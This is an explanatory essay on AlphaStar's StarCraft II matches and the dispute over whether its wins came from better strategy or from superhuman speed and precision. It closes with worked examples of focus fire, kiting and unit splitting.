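# Strategic competence and mechanical precision in game-playing AI: how they come apart and how evaluators tell them apart

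## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and the question the matches raised

When a computer program beats a professional at a fast strategy game, it may have chosen a better army, picked a better moment to attack or guessed better about what the opponent was hiding. It may also have made ordinary choices and carried them out faster and more exactly than a human can. Strategic competence is skill at choosing what to do and at changing course when the opponent does. Mechanical precision is skill at carrying out a chosen action, which includes speed, reaction time, accuracy and the control of many things at once. Most wins draw on both, and the final score does not show how much each contributed.

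The best-known argument of this kind concerns AlphaStar, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind developed to play the video game StarCraft II. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players in ten straight games. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), attributed the wins to better decisions, but *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes a widespread complaint that the program had simply controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human. Understanding how people could disagree about the same recordings requires a little knowledge of the game.

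### The game and its vocabulary

In StarCraft II, two players start on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe winning as four steps: collecting resources, constructing buildings that produce soldiers, assembling an army, and destroying all the opponent's buildings. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour.

Workers collect minerals and a gas called vespene. The game's basic dilemma is whether to spend these resources on more workers, which increase later income, or on soldiers, which provide safety now. A player who buys only workers will eventually be rich, unless the opponent's army arrives first. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) explains that players must also keep up enough supply capacity to support their units and work through a technology tree to unlock stronger ones.

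Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, StarCraft players typically see only the parts of the map where they have units. The rest is hidden by the "fog of war". To learn what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to scout, which early in a game is often a single worker walking into the enemy base. Scouting matters because any plan can be beaten by some other plan, so a player benefits from knowing which one the opponent has chosen. DeepMind compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason.

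In StarCraft II, both players act whenever they can instead of taking turns. The game engine updates the world 16 or 22.4 times a second, depending on the speed setting. The screen shows only one part of the map in detail, so a player directing a battle is not watching the base, where buildings finish their orders and sit idle until the player gives them new ones.

Each player also picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and buildings and call for different strategies, and most professionals specialise in one race.

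Players divide the game into macro and micro. Macro is the management of economy, production and expansion. PC Gamer's *Starcraft II Glossary* describes it as everything a player does outside battle to build an army. For example, a player might notice that two of three factories are idle and put them back to work. Micro is the moment-to-moment control of individual units, mostly in combat, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of the line of fire until the enemy picks a new target, then sending the soldier back in. Saving damaged units preserves an army's firepower. Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)* gives the example of two damaged Stalkers, which are ranged Protoss units, doing more damage than one undamaged Stalker and one dead one.

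Macro and micro each require both strategic competence and mechanical precision. Macro includes keeping a dozen buildings busy in the middle of a battle, which takes very quick hands, and micro includes deciding that a fight is lost and retreating, which takes judgement. Scouting needs both skills at once, since a player has to keep the scout alive through good control to learn anything worth planning around.

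A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). According to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, the count generally includes every command, even selections, and there is no standard way to calculate it. If a player selects a soldier, orders it across the map and then repeats the order twice from habit, that counts as four actions, though only the first two had an effect. People typically make between 30 and 300 actions per minute, rising roughly with skill, and according to Vinyals and colleagues (2017), professionals often spike above 500. StarCraft II also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which excludes commands judged to have no effect.

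### How AlphaStar learned to play

AlphaStar chose its moves using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on what the agent has observed. The policy was a neural network. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write it as π(a | s, z), where a is the next action, s is the history of everything the agent has seen and done so far in the game, and z is a summary of a human player's strategy, such as the order in which that player put up the first buildings (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published by DeepMind in *Nature* in October 2019). The researchers used z to help train the agents, but left it out when the agents later played people online and let the network settle on its own strategy.

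A StarCraft II agent has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, and the game's result comes only after thousands of actions, so learning to play from scratch is close to hopeless. DeepMind's first attempts, in 2017, used standard reinforcement learning without human examples, and the agents made no significant progress on the full game.

AlphaStar therefore began with imitation. DeepMind took 971,000 replays, or recordings of human games, from players in roughly the top 22 per cent. The researchers trained a network to predict what the player did next from the situation at each moment of a replay. They then tuned it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players.

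The team then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays games and an algorithm adjusts its network based on the results. A win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Roughly, choices that led to better results than the agent had predicted became more probable, and those that led to worse results became less probable. The team also penalised the network for diverging from the imitation policy. Without that penalty, the agents might have stopped trying most of the strategies that people use.

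The opponents in these games were other versions of AlphaStar. Training against copies or past versions of oneself is called self-play, and its advantage is that the opponents improve along with the learner. DeepMind's later post *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019) again uses rock-paper-scissors, this time to illustrate a well-known fault of self-play. An agent that prefers rock is replaced by one that prefers paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, but the last is no better than the first. DeepMind's remedy was a league, a growing population of current and past agents that all served as opponents. In the 2019 *Nature* version, some agents served only to expose the flaws of others.

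For the agents that played the two professionals, DeepMind ran the league for 14 days, during which each agent accumulated up to 200 years of play. For the *Nature* version, it ran a new league for 44 days, which produced almost 900 saved players.

### The matches, December 2018 to October 2019

DeepMind and Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, announced their joint project in November 2016. Progress was slow enough that on 3 November 2018 Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, turned down a suggestion that people might play the agent that day. According to Korzekwa, he said it was "still a bit early in the research".

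Less than six weeks later, on 12 December, AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, by five games to nil. Wünsch is a professional Zerg player, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could then play only Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind still rates his Protoss at Grandmaster level, the top league of the game's online ranking. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. This result is more telling because Komincz specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

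DeepMind kept both matches secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, Komincz played one more game, against a new prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do. He won by finding a weakness in how the agent managed its units. In *Have Hope, Humanity*, written for *Fortune*, Newcomb (2019) counted one win for the professionals in eleven games. They faced a different agent in each game.

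On 10 July 2019 the two companies announced a much broader test, in which AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, which ranks players online and pairs them with opponents of similar strength. Blizzard's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, set out the terms. Players could opt in to the chance of meeting AlphaStar, which would play under an anonymous account. It could play all three races. It would play through a camera-like view, with tighter limits on its actions than in the January demonstration, and would not learn from the games.

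DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the ladder at three stages of training. The ladder measures strength by Match Making Rating (MMR), which works much like Elo in chess.

| Version | Training | Ladder games per race | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation only | 30 | Above 84%, with an average rating of 3,699 |
| Mid | Imitation, then 27 days in the league | 60 | Within the top 0.5% |
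| Final | Imitation, then 44 days in the league | 30 | Above 99.8%, with ratings of 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran) and 5,835 (Zerg) |

AlphaStar played anonymously, but according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind began switching accounts. The final version won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking opponents. All three of its ratings were at Grandmaster level, and the *Nature* paper reporting them appeared on 30 October 2019.

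These are very strong results. They placed AlphaStar in the top 0.2 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European ladder, a group of about 180 people, though not at the top of that group. The computer scientist Dave Churchill called it the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game to date, but also told Scientific American that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Each final rating rests on only 30 games, so the gaps between the three races deserve less weight than the overall standing.

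Researchers still use StarCraft II. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) both give AlphaStar's league as an example of how to train an agent for the game. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) credits AlphaStar with superhuman performance, which the ladder ratings do not support, and also points to its prohibitive computing requirements and limited generalisation. Some later work uses a text version of the game that leaves out most of the micro. The newest specialised agents are ordinary programs that language models write. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave AI coding agents a description of StarCraft II, a raw interface and an empty file, and then tested the programs they produced, which play without consulting any model. The best programs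 beat the game's built-in opponent at every level where it does not cheat. At the hardest level, where it does, three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 games out of 16, while those by Anthropic's older Fable 5 won none. In the older game StarCraft: Brood War, the top human-written programs are still better. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each model one hour to write a program for that game, and the best model's programs won only 7 per cent of their games against three of the top human-written ones. Both tests set programs against programs, so neither shows how the new agents would do against a professional player.

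## Mechanical precision and the dispute over AlphaStar's speed

Critics said AlphaStar won through mechanical precision. That phrase covers at least five separate abilities, and StarCraft players have a standard measure of only one of them.

### The parts of mechanical precision

The most familiar part of mechanical precision is rate of action, the number of commands a player can give in a set time. It limits how many units a player can direct separately in a fight. Korzekwa points out that simple StarCraft II programs have for years controlled dozens of units individually, which no human can do.

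Reaction time is the delay between an event and the player's response to it.

Accuracy is whether a command reaches the target the player meant. A human has to click on one soldier in a moving crowd. AlphaStar put the unit's identifier and the coordinates directly into the command, so it couldn't misclick or press the wrong key. It also received exact game data instead of a picture. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote two posts about the matches in early 2019, thinks this probably made it easier to concentrate fire on an enemy unit without wasting shots on one that was already finished.

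Breadth of attention is how much of the game a player can follow and control at once. In one game Komincz built Dark Templars, soldiers that are almost invisible. A human opponent can see the faint shimmer of a walking Dark Templar only by looking at the right part of the map at the right time. AlphaStar's data included the hidden unit and its position. According to Irpan, AlphaStar started building Observers, which reveal such units, the instant the Templars came into range.

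Finally, human players slip and get tired. Irpan quotes the StarCraft commentator Sean Plott on how often even professionals make mistakes, such as losing track of their transport ships, leaving one worker at a gas source that needs several, and forgetting to build new bases. Strong players exploit these mistakes. After losing to AlphaStar, Komincz told DeepMind he had realised how much his own play "relies on forcing mistakes". Part of that skill was of no use against a program, which can make terrible decisions but doesn't get tired or press the wrong key.

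### What APM and EPM leave out

APM measures rate of action and none of the other four. It also measures rate rather badly, because it counts a well-aimed order during a battle the same as a key tapped out of habit. Korzekwa tested this by playing the game's built-in opponent twice in one day, once normally and once while adding as many pointless commands as he could. His APM rose from 50 to 130, but the two games went about equally well.

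EPM is meant to fix this by leaving out commands that have no effect, but somebody has to decide which commands those are. Liquipedia calls the idea of a "redundant" command a strong assumption, because it presumes that there is one efficient way to play. A player with an unreliable connection, for example, has good reason to give the same order twice. Some tactics also produce a high EPM by their nature. Players who raid with Mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit, constantly order them to move so that they bunch together, and EPM counts all of those orders as effective.

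EPM also doesn't measure how hard each command is to give. In their 2019 *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues published the EPM of human players as StarCraft II reports it. Zerg players averaged 205, but the highest figure among them was 4,166, or nearly 70 effective commands a second. That is faster than anyone can press keys, so the player was probably holding one down. Zerg players produce soldiers by turning larvae into eggs, often many at a time, and a held key repeats the order for each one. Korzekwa notes that with the right computer settings a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, or over 6,000 APM. He also examined a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, reached 600 APM. About a third of those commands came from held keys. The held-key commands all had an effect, so a count of effective actions would include them, though they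 needed almost no precision.

A human and a program can therefore have the same APM, or even the same EPM, while performing actions of very different difficulty. DeepMind began its case for AlphaStar by comparing APM.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's announcement of January 2019 gave three pieces of evidence and drew a conclusion from them:

1. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. DeepMind's chart puts the means at 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch.
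2. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed.
3. A new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map was almost as strong, on DeepMind's internal ratings, as one that saw the whole map.
4. AlphaStar therefore owed its wins to better decisions, in both macro and micro, and not to faster clicking, faster reactions or its direct connection to the game.

The conclusion does not address accuracy. DeepMind did say that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise" than a professional's, but offered no evidence about how much this mattered. Even if all three pieces of evidence hold up, AlphaStar could still have won because of its accuracy.

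On 29 January, five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification beneath the APM chart, explaining that rapid-fire hotkeys and a way of regrouping units that generates extra commands had inflated Wünsch's number. This leaves Komincz as the only useful human comparison. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than those of both players. This is a considerable concession, because a burst of effective commands at the right moment can decide a game, but DeepMind did not change its conclusion about click-rate.

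### What happened during the bursts

Average APM is a poor measure of speed in StarCraft because a player has little to do in the first minutes and far too much to do in a large battle. In a September 2019 analysis of the replays, Korzekwa examined when each side was fast and what it was doing at the time.

He started with the second game against Komincz, in which Komincz averaged 270 APM and AlphaStar 180. DeepMind's averages are higher for both, possibly because they cover more games and count commands differently, but AlphaStar is roughly 30 per cent slower either way. Komincz was also faster at his peak, reaching 615 APM over five seconds against AlphaStar's 495, so on these numbers alone DeepMind appears to be right.

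But the lists of commands show that the two players were doing different things at their peaks. Komincz reached his early in the game, when very little was happening. He was using two hotkeys to switch between his workers and his main building, without giving new orders to either. Korzekwa doesn't know why, but suggests that Komincz may have been warming up his fingers, watching two things at once or just keeping busy. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game, and most of its commands there required precise timing. It also gave a few orders back at its base.

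To find out how fast humans are in battle, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, then looked for tournament replays featuring them. He found 51 replays and used 15, discarding those that were too old to open or that repeated a player, a map or a pairing of races, and stopping once he had enough data. He used a replay tool called Scelight to divide each game into five-second blocks and noted each player's three highest peaks in speed. He then watched the replays to see whether the player was mainly fighting then, and added two to four more blocks per player from combat. He also measured AlphaStar's five games against Komincz.

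| APM over five seconds | Professionals against each other | AlphaStar against Komincz |
|---|---|---|
| Common peaks outside combat | Up to about 550–600 | Not the relevant peaks, since AlphaStar was fastest in combat |
| Peaks in combat | Mostly 200–350, with some higher | Above 400 in 14 cases, and above 500 in 6 of the bursts |
| Lowest combat peak in a game the player won | 215 | Just under 500 |

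A few of the human combat peaks were well above 350 APM, but Korzekwa found that those players were mixing production orders and repeated clicks into the fighting, as Serral had. He could not say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat alone. AlphaStar's bursts contained no repeated clicks and no idle switching between groups. In five seconds at 500 APM, it gave about 42 commands, all aimed exactly, compared with about 18 for the professional who won with a peak of 215 APM.

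AlphaStar did have a speed limit, which Irpan reports as 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a minute, set after DeepMind consulted professionals. That allowed 50 commands in five seconds, 100 in fifteen and 300 in sixty, so the agent could issue few commands for a while and then many when a fight began. It could give all 50 commands in the first two seconds of a five-second window, a rate of 1,500 APM. Viewers of the broadcast saw momentary readings of 900 and even 1,500. Vinyals and colleagues later warned that converting between an agent's actions and the APM that the game displays is not straightforward, so a reading of 1,500 may not mean 25 separate commands a second.

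The limit allowed this because DeepMind modelled it on professionals' total APM. Much of a professional's 600 APM comes from held keys and nervous tapping, while AlphaStar could use every action for a useful order. The agent therefore stayed within a human number of actions while doing things in battle that no human could do. I think this explains most of the disagreement between DeepMind and its critics, who were both describing the same games correctly.

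Korzekwa lists several ways his measurements could be wrong. Reddit users may have overlooked some fast players. He decided by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert at the game. Scelight seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the blocks are only five seconds long. The choice of five seconds was also somewhat arbitrary. Scelight leaves out some actions, such as camera movements, and Korzekwa did not check closely what else it might omit.

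Some of these problems make his finding more conservative. He looked for the fastest humans, so his sample should overstate how fast professionals usually are. Production orders given during a fight also inflate the human combat figures. The timing errors could bias the result in either direction. The human sample has only 15 games, so somebody could well find a professional who reached 500 APM in a real fight, but AlphaStar did so repeatedly in a handful of games against one opponent.

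### Reaction time

DeepMind's figure of 350 milliseconds is much harder to assess. Korzekwa's analysis doesn't address it, because he measured rates of action rather than reaction times.

The 350-millisecond figure is an average, which can mislead because, as the *Nature* paper explains, an AlphaStar agent chooses how long to wait before it next looks at the game. In the later version described in that paper, the wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, and processing and the network added about 110 milliseconds. An agent that has chosen a long wait will react late to a surprise, while one that has chosen a short wait, perhaps because a battle is under way, can react much sooner than the average suggests. If the agents of December 2018 worked in the same way, the 350-millisecond average, like the average APM, combines quiet periods with intense ones.

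Consistency matters too. Irpan gives an example from Dota 2, a team game in which each player controls one hero. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, had a reaction time of 250 milliseconds, which its makers described as within human limits. A human opponent chose a hero called Axe, planning to jump next to enemies and catch them before they could respond. OpenAI Five disabled Axe every time he jumped into range, which made the plan useless. A good human player might manage this now and then, but no one would expect it every time.

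DeepMind's claim about reactions may be true, but a mean delay doesn't establish it. To settle it, one would want to compare the distribution of AlphaStar's delays during combat with the distribution of Komincz's.

### The camera

In its ten wins, AlphaStar could see everything on the map not hidden by the fog of war. Korzekwa thinks this was probably a significant advantage. The agent spent no actions on looking around, and it could control groups of units in distant places at the same time, which it did very effectively against Komincz.

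DeepMind answered that AlphaStar seemed to focus its attention anyway, because its agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, similar to both professionals. But that rate only measures how often the agents moved their activity from one place to another. AlphaStar still received full information about its units in places where it wasn't acting, while Komincz knew very little about the places he wasn't looking at.

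The stronger evidence came from a direct comparison, in which DeepMind trained two new agents against the league, one that saw the whole map and one that used a camera. After seven days both were rated above 7,000 MMR on the internal leaderboard, with the camera agent slightly behind. There is little reason to treat these internal figures as ladder ratings, since AlphaStar's best rating on the European ladder was later only 6,275, although that version played under tighter limits.

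The camera agent then lost its one public game to Komincz. Korzekwa considers three explanations.

One explanation is that the agent could not manage the camera. It seemed worse than the earlier agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to divide its army. Besides spending a few actions on moving the camera, the agent has to remember what is happening in the places it can't currently see.

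Another explanation is that the agent had not trained for long enough. It had trained for about as long as the agents that beat Wünsch, which was half as long as those that beat Komincz. In DeepMind's internal games, the agents that beat Komincz won 94 per cent of the time against the ones that beat Wünsch. A gap of that size could explain the loss even if the camera made no difference.

The remaining possibility is that all the agents had serious flaws and Komincz needed a few games to find one. An agent learns to answer only the tactics that other agents try against it. If none of them had tried Komincz's method of harassment, the agents that beat him in December may have been just as vulnerable. A commenter on Korzekwa's article points out how simple the failure was. Komincz kept threatening the base with a flying transport, and the agent followed it with three Oracles, which can't shoot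 at aircraft. A single Phoenix, a fighter that can, would have dealt with the transport.

Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, though he finds the third explanation hard to dismiss. I would give that explanation more weight. Seeing the whole map would have made the transport easier to follow, but the agent was already following it, and its mistake was in what it built. Still, this was one game, and all three explanations could be true at once.

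A later DeepMind experiment gives better evidence of the camera's effect. Vinyals and colleagues tested agents that had learned only by imitating humans against the game's built-in "elite" opponent. Agents with the whole-map view won 96 per cent of their games and agents with the camera won 87 per cent, so the camera roughly tripled the losses. These agents were far weaker than the ones that played Komincz, and further training may close some of the gap. But the *Nature* paper states that the camera view reduces performance, which supports DeepMind's original argument less well than the earlier description "almost as strong".

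Even if the camera agent had been as strong as the agent that saw the whole map, the comparison could not have shown as much as DeepMind wanted. Equal strength would have been good evidence that AlphaStar didn't need to see the whole map, but it would not have been evidence about click rate, because an agent with a camera can still hold back its actions and then issue a burst of perfectly aimed commands.

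### Pietikäinen's critique

Aleksi Pietikäinen criticized DeepMind more sharply in an online essay quoted by the website Boing Boing. He argued that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind said it had prevented the agent from doing what is physically impossible for humans, but Pietikäinen argued that it had failed and most likely knew it. He attributed the failure to spam clicking, the human habit of giving needless commands.

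Korzekwa's measurements and DeepMind's clarification both support the first claim. Others had noticed this straight away, and the news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* compared some of AlphaStar's flanking moves and Stalker control to the play of bots with extremely high APM.

The claim that DeepMind knew is much weaker. DeepMind had set a limit, asked professionals about it and published a chart of the results. These actions fit an honest mistake about what a human's 600 APM consists of. Boing Boing itself leaned towards this reading, suggesting that the company had been fooled by the agent's relatively slow average.

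The most interesting of the three theories is Pietikäinen's suspicion that spam clicking forced DeepMind to loosen AlphaStar's action limit. AlphaStar began by imitating human replays, so it would have learned to click needlessly, as humans do. Under a tight limit, those wasted clicks would have left too few for playing the game. With the looser limit, the agent could discover strategies that depend on superhuman bursts of speed, and it had no reason to give them up.

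This theory has some support, since DeepMind confirmed that AlphaStar's APM was low partly because the agent mimicked human play from replays. But for the theory to hold, the agent must have wasted clicks during training and then stopped wasting them in the moments that count. Korzekwa found no spam in the bursts, and if they had consisted of spam, they would have been no more superhuman than Komincz's idle tapping. An agent could in principle learn to use an allowance for wasted clicks on effective actions instead. Pietikäinen offered this as a suspicion, though, and the public evidence can be explained without it. A limit modelled on human totals would produce the same bursts even if DeepMind had never loosened its restrictions.

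### Whether speed decided the matches

Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks the question is harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics believed. He is more confident that the speed advantage was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match" against Komincz. His data support this narrower claim well, since AlphaStar was faster in combat than any human in the sample. They can't show how a slower AlphaStar would have done, because no such games took place. Strategy and speed can compensate for each other, but nobody knew how much of one was needed to replace the other. Korzekwa could not tell whether an agent with undisputedly human speed would be very difficult to build or would need only a couple more weeks of training.

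He also surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an online group early in 2019. All 20 people who gave usable answers thought AlphaStar's control of its units in combat was an important factor, and they rated its peak APM and its ability to play without moving the camera as the two most important of twelve considerations. I wouldn't give the survey much weight, because respondents rated their own expertise in StarCraft II at 4.6 out of 10 on average, and most had presumably heard the complaints already.

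Irpan gives the best defense of DeepMind. He argues that speed alone can't explain AlphaStar's wins, because bots with thousands of APM had existed for years and none had come close to professional level. Before AlphaStar, it was an open question whether a program could beat a professional even with no limit on its speed. Irpan adds that controlling units well involves many small decisions about whether to advance or retreat, based on which units are nearby, who has the better position and where the rest of the enemy's army might be. He was impressed by how well AlphaStar made these decisions.

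This is a good argument that AlphaStar was not merely fast, but it doesn't show that DeepMind was right to conclude that superior clicking hadn't caused the wins. AlphaStar may have needed both better judgement than earlier bots had and better control than humans have. The evidence fits that view better than either side's original position. Irpan concedes that the contest wasn't fair, and that it is hard to see how Komincz had a chance against micro of that quality.

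Irpan also has a plausible explanation for why people were so angry. DeepMind had said that AlphaStar's speed was within human limits, and viewers took this as a promise that it would play like a very good human. Then they watched it do something no human could. Irpan suspects that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of actions per minute throughout.

He proposed tightening the limits, perhaps with a cap on each single second, and seeing what happened. Irpan (2019) forecast the outcome in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*. With the camera as the only new restriction, he expected AlphaStar to be able to beat any professional, with any race, within a year. With an added cap of 700 APM on bursts, he thought this less likely but still more likely than not. He suspected that the existing strategies would falter and that continued training would find others that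 worked. AlphaStar's ladder results eight months later, under tighter limits than in January, still fell short of beating every professional.

He picked 700 actions per minute because it seemed roughly in line with Komincz's bursts. But on Korzekwa's evidence, Komincz's highest peaks came from tapping hotkeys while nothing was happening. A cap of 700 applied to each second would have ruled out AlphaStar's most extreme moments, but it would still have permitted the sustained bursts of 500 that Korzekwa found in its winning battles. A cap meant to limit AlphaStar to human speed in battle would have to be based on how fast humans act while fighting.

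By October 2019 DeepMind had changed its description of the matches. The *Nature* paper calls the agents that played Wünsch and Komincz a preliminary version that was "less restricted in how often it could act". It also includes a statement from Wünsch, who had by then joined the project and become a co-author. He wrote that the newer AlphaStar felt very different from the one in the January show match, and that its control was excellent without feeling superhuman. He was therefore not a neutral judge, but few people were better placed to compare the two versions.

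How fast a program may act also affects what its victory means. David Choi, a joint first author of the *Nature* paper, illustrates this with chess in a 2020 thesis based on his research at DeepMind. Under the same rules, chess with no time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a limit of one microsecond makes it an exercise in writing efficient code, with hardly any room for planning. StarCraft's designers built their game around the limits of human hands and attention, and Vinyals and colleagues accept that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. They also say that no notion of fairness is universally accepted for such matches. DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard's staff to set the conditions for the ladder games.

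## How exact unit control wins battles

Korzekwa describes the battle that probably won AlphaStar its second game against Komincz. The agent kept its units bunched together and away from dangerous spots while shooting the most vulnerable enemies first and using a special ability to lift others off the ground so that they couldn't fight. Once most of Komincz's army was gone, it sent units to attack his workers. StarCraft players know all of these tactics, and TorchCraftAI's *Micromanagement Scenarios Tutorial*, a Facebook project's guide for people who build StarCraft programs, explains the basic ones in a single paragraph. But they work far better when a player carries them out exactly, and simple arithmetic shows why.

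### Concentrating fire without wasting it

A wounded unit in StarCraft deals as much damage as a healthy one, so lightly damaging many enemies doesn't reduce their fire. Players use the term "focus fire" for having several units shoot the same target to kill it sooner, which stops it from shooting for the rest of the battle.

Suppose two sides have four units each. Every unit has 40 hit points and deals 10 damage per volley, and both sides fire at the same moment. Side A aims all its units at one enemy at a time, while side B spreads its fire evenly.

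| Volley | B's units firing | Total damage to A | Hit points left on each A unit | B's units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 22.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 17.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

A wins after four volleys and loses no units. (The fractions are averages. With whole shots, two of A's units would finish with 10 hit points and two with 20.) The armies were identical, but A fired 16 shots to B's 10 because B's units kept dying before they could fire again. If B had concentrated its fire as well as A did, neither side would have had an advantage.

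Focus fire can also make up for having weaker units. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Micro Battles in StarCraft 2*, Prins (2023) trained a small neural network on a standard exercise in which nine Marines, the basic Terran soldiers, face four Roaches, which are stronger Zerg units. According to Prins, the Marines can win only if they all attack together and shoot one Roach at a time.

Too much concentration wastes shots, though, which players call overkill. If six of the units from the example aim at one enemy with 40 hit points, they deal 60 damage and waste 20 of it. If four units shoot the first enemy and two shoot a second, they waste nothing, and the second enemy is half dead when the next volley begins. Over two volleys, six units that divide their fire correctly kill three enemies, while six that always share a target kill only two.

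The extra kill takes much more control. A human can order a whole group to attack one enemy with a single click. To split the group four and two, the player has to select each part separately, and the correct split changes with every volley. A program that knows every enemy's exact hit points and can give each unit its own order only needs subtraction to work out the split.

Schneider and Buro (2015), in *StarCraft Unit Motion*, describe a simple script called No-Overkill Damage Per Second, which tries each turn to deal as much damage as possible without dealing any enemy more than it takes to kill it. Some overkill remains because shots don't always add up exactly to an enemy's remaining hit points. A related script also decides which enemy to shoot first. It divides the damage each enemy deals per frame by that enemy's remaining hit points, and attacks the one with the highest result. If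 two enemies deal the same damage per frame, but one has 10 hit points left and the other has 40, the one with 10 scores four times as high.

Programs that learn through trial and error can discover focus fire, but they sometimes overdo it. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016) compared several learning methods on battles in the original StarCraft. With 15 Marines against 16, one method focused fire so heavily that the Marines bumped into each other on the way to the same target. The paper's own method did better. Its Marines concentrated on particular targets but switched to others within range, so most of them kept shooting. In a battle between Wraiths, which are aircraft, another method won much more often because it learned focus fire, but it still sent more than six Wraiths after a single target. The paper suggests that the extra Wraiths may have been insurance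 in case one was shot down.

### Withdrawing and attacking in retreat

Withdrawing damaged units defends against focus fire. Suppose three enemies, each dealing 10 damage per volley, concentrate on one of four units with 40 hit points each. After one volley, their target has 10 left. If it stays, it dies in the next volley, and after four volleys the enemies have dealt 120 damage and killed three units. But if each damaged unit steps out of range after a single volley, the same 120 damage leaves all four alive with 10 hit points each. Withdrawal forces the enemy to spread its fire, and side B lost the earlier battle by spreading its own.

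A unit that retreats too early gives up shots it could safely have fired, and one that retreats too late dies. Even in a well-timed retreat, the unit loses some shots while it is moving.

Kiting is a way of retreating while losing almost no firing time. Most units need a pause between shots, called a cooldown, and a player can move them during it. A fast unit with a long range fires at a slower pursuer, runs while its weapon recharges, turns, fires and runs again. If the pursuer has a shorter range, it may never get close enough to attack.

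How well kiting works depends on fractions of a second. Suppose a unit can fire once a second, has to stand still for a quarter of a second to do so, and runs at 3 metres per second, while its pursuer runs at 2. In each one-second cycle the unit covers 2.25 metres and the pursuer covers 2, so the pursuer never catches up. Now suppose the unit uses the same tactic but starts running a quarter of a second late after each shot. It covers only 1.5 metres per cycle, so the pursuer gains half a metre each time and eventually catches it.

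Schneider and Buro found a delay of about this length in the original StarCraft while working on UAlbertaBot, a program that plans its battles in a simplified simulator. They had the simulator plan a fight between a Dragoon, a Protoss unit that shoots from a distance, and a Zealot, which has to get close to attack. In the plan, the Dragoon moved into range, fired, backed away while its weapon recharged and came forward again. Schneider and Buro then gave the same commands, frame by frame, in the real game and recorded where the two units went.

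The real units drifted from the plan, and the error grew each time one received an order to move. To find out why, Schneider and Buro marched units back and forth and measured the delay between an order and the first movement 50 times for each unit type. The delay averaged about six frames, or a quarter of a second at the game's 24 frames per second. The simulator had left out this delay, so enemies could hit units that it had placed safely out of range, and some units failed to get close enough to fire. Adding the six frames to the simulator removed most of the error.

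Giving more commands doesn't always help. In the original StarCraft, an order that arrives while a unit is attacking can cancel the shot, and Dragoons are especially prone to this. TorchCraftAI's scripted opponents therefore send a new attack order only when a unit's target changes.

### Spreading out and exploiting targeting rules

Some weapons damage everything within a small area, so a tightly packed army is more vulnerable to them. Banelings, for example, are Zerg units that run at the enemy and explode, and one Baneling can badly damage a whole group of Marines standing close together. Players defend against this by splitting the group so that each explosion reaches as few Marines as possible.

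The best-known demonstration of splitting is a bot called Automaton 2000. A Swedish player and a friend, signing as Gadd and Blid, posted it on Team Liquid's forum on 7 April 2011, after a weekend's work. They wrote it in StarCraft II's map editor to see how much the game's units could do under perfect control. In one test, 20 Marines killed 40 Banelings without a loss by splitting up and kiting at the same time. In the other, 100 Zerglings charged 20 siege tanks, which fire explosive shells from long range. Zerglings are small, fast and fragile, and have to touch an enemy to hurt it. All 20 tanks died and 19 Zerglings survived.

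The Zerglings won because Automaton could predict where each shell would land. In *automaton 2000 micro bot*, Gadd and Blid explain that a tank normally fires at the closest Zergling. When a tank's target died and the tank began to aim again, the bot identified the closest Zergling and moved its neighbours away before the shell arrived, so the shell killed only that Zergling.

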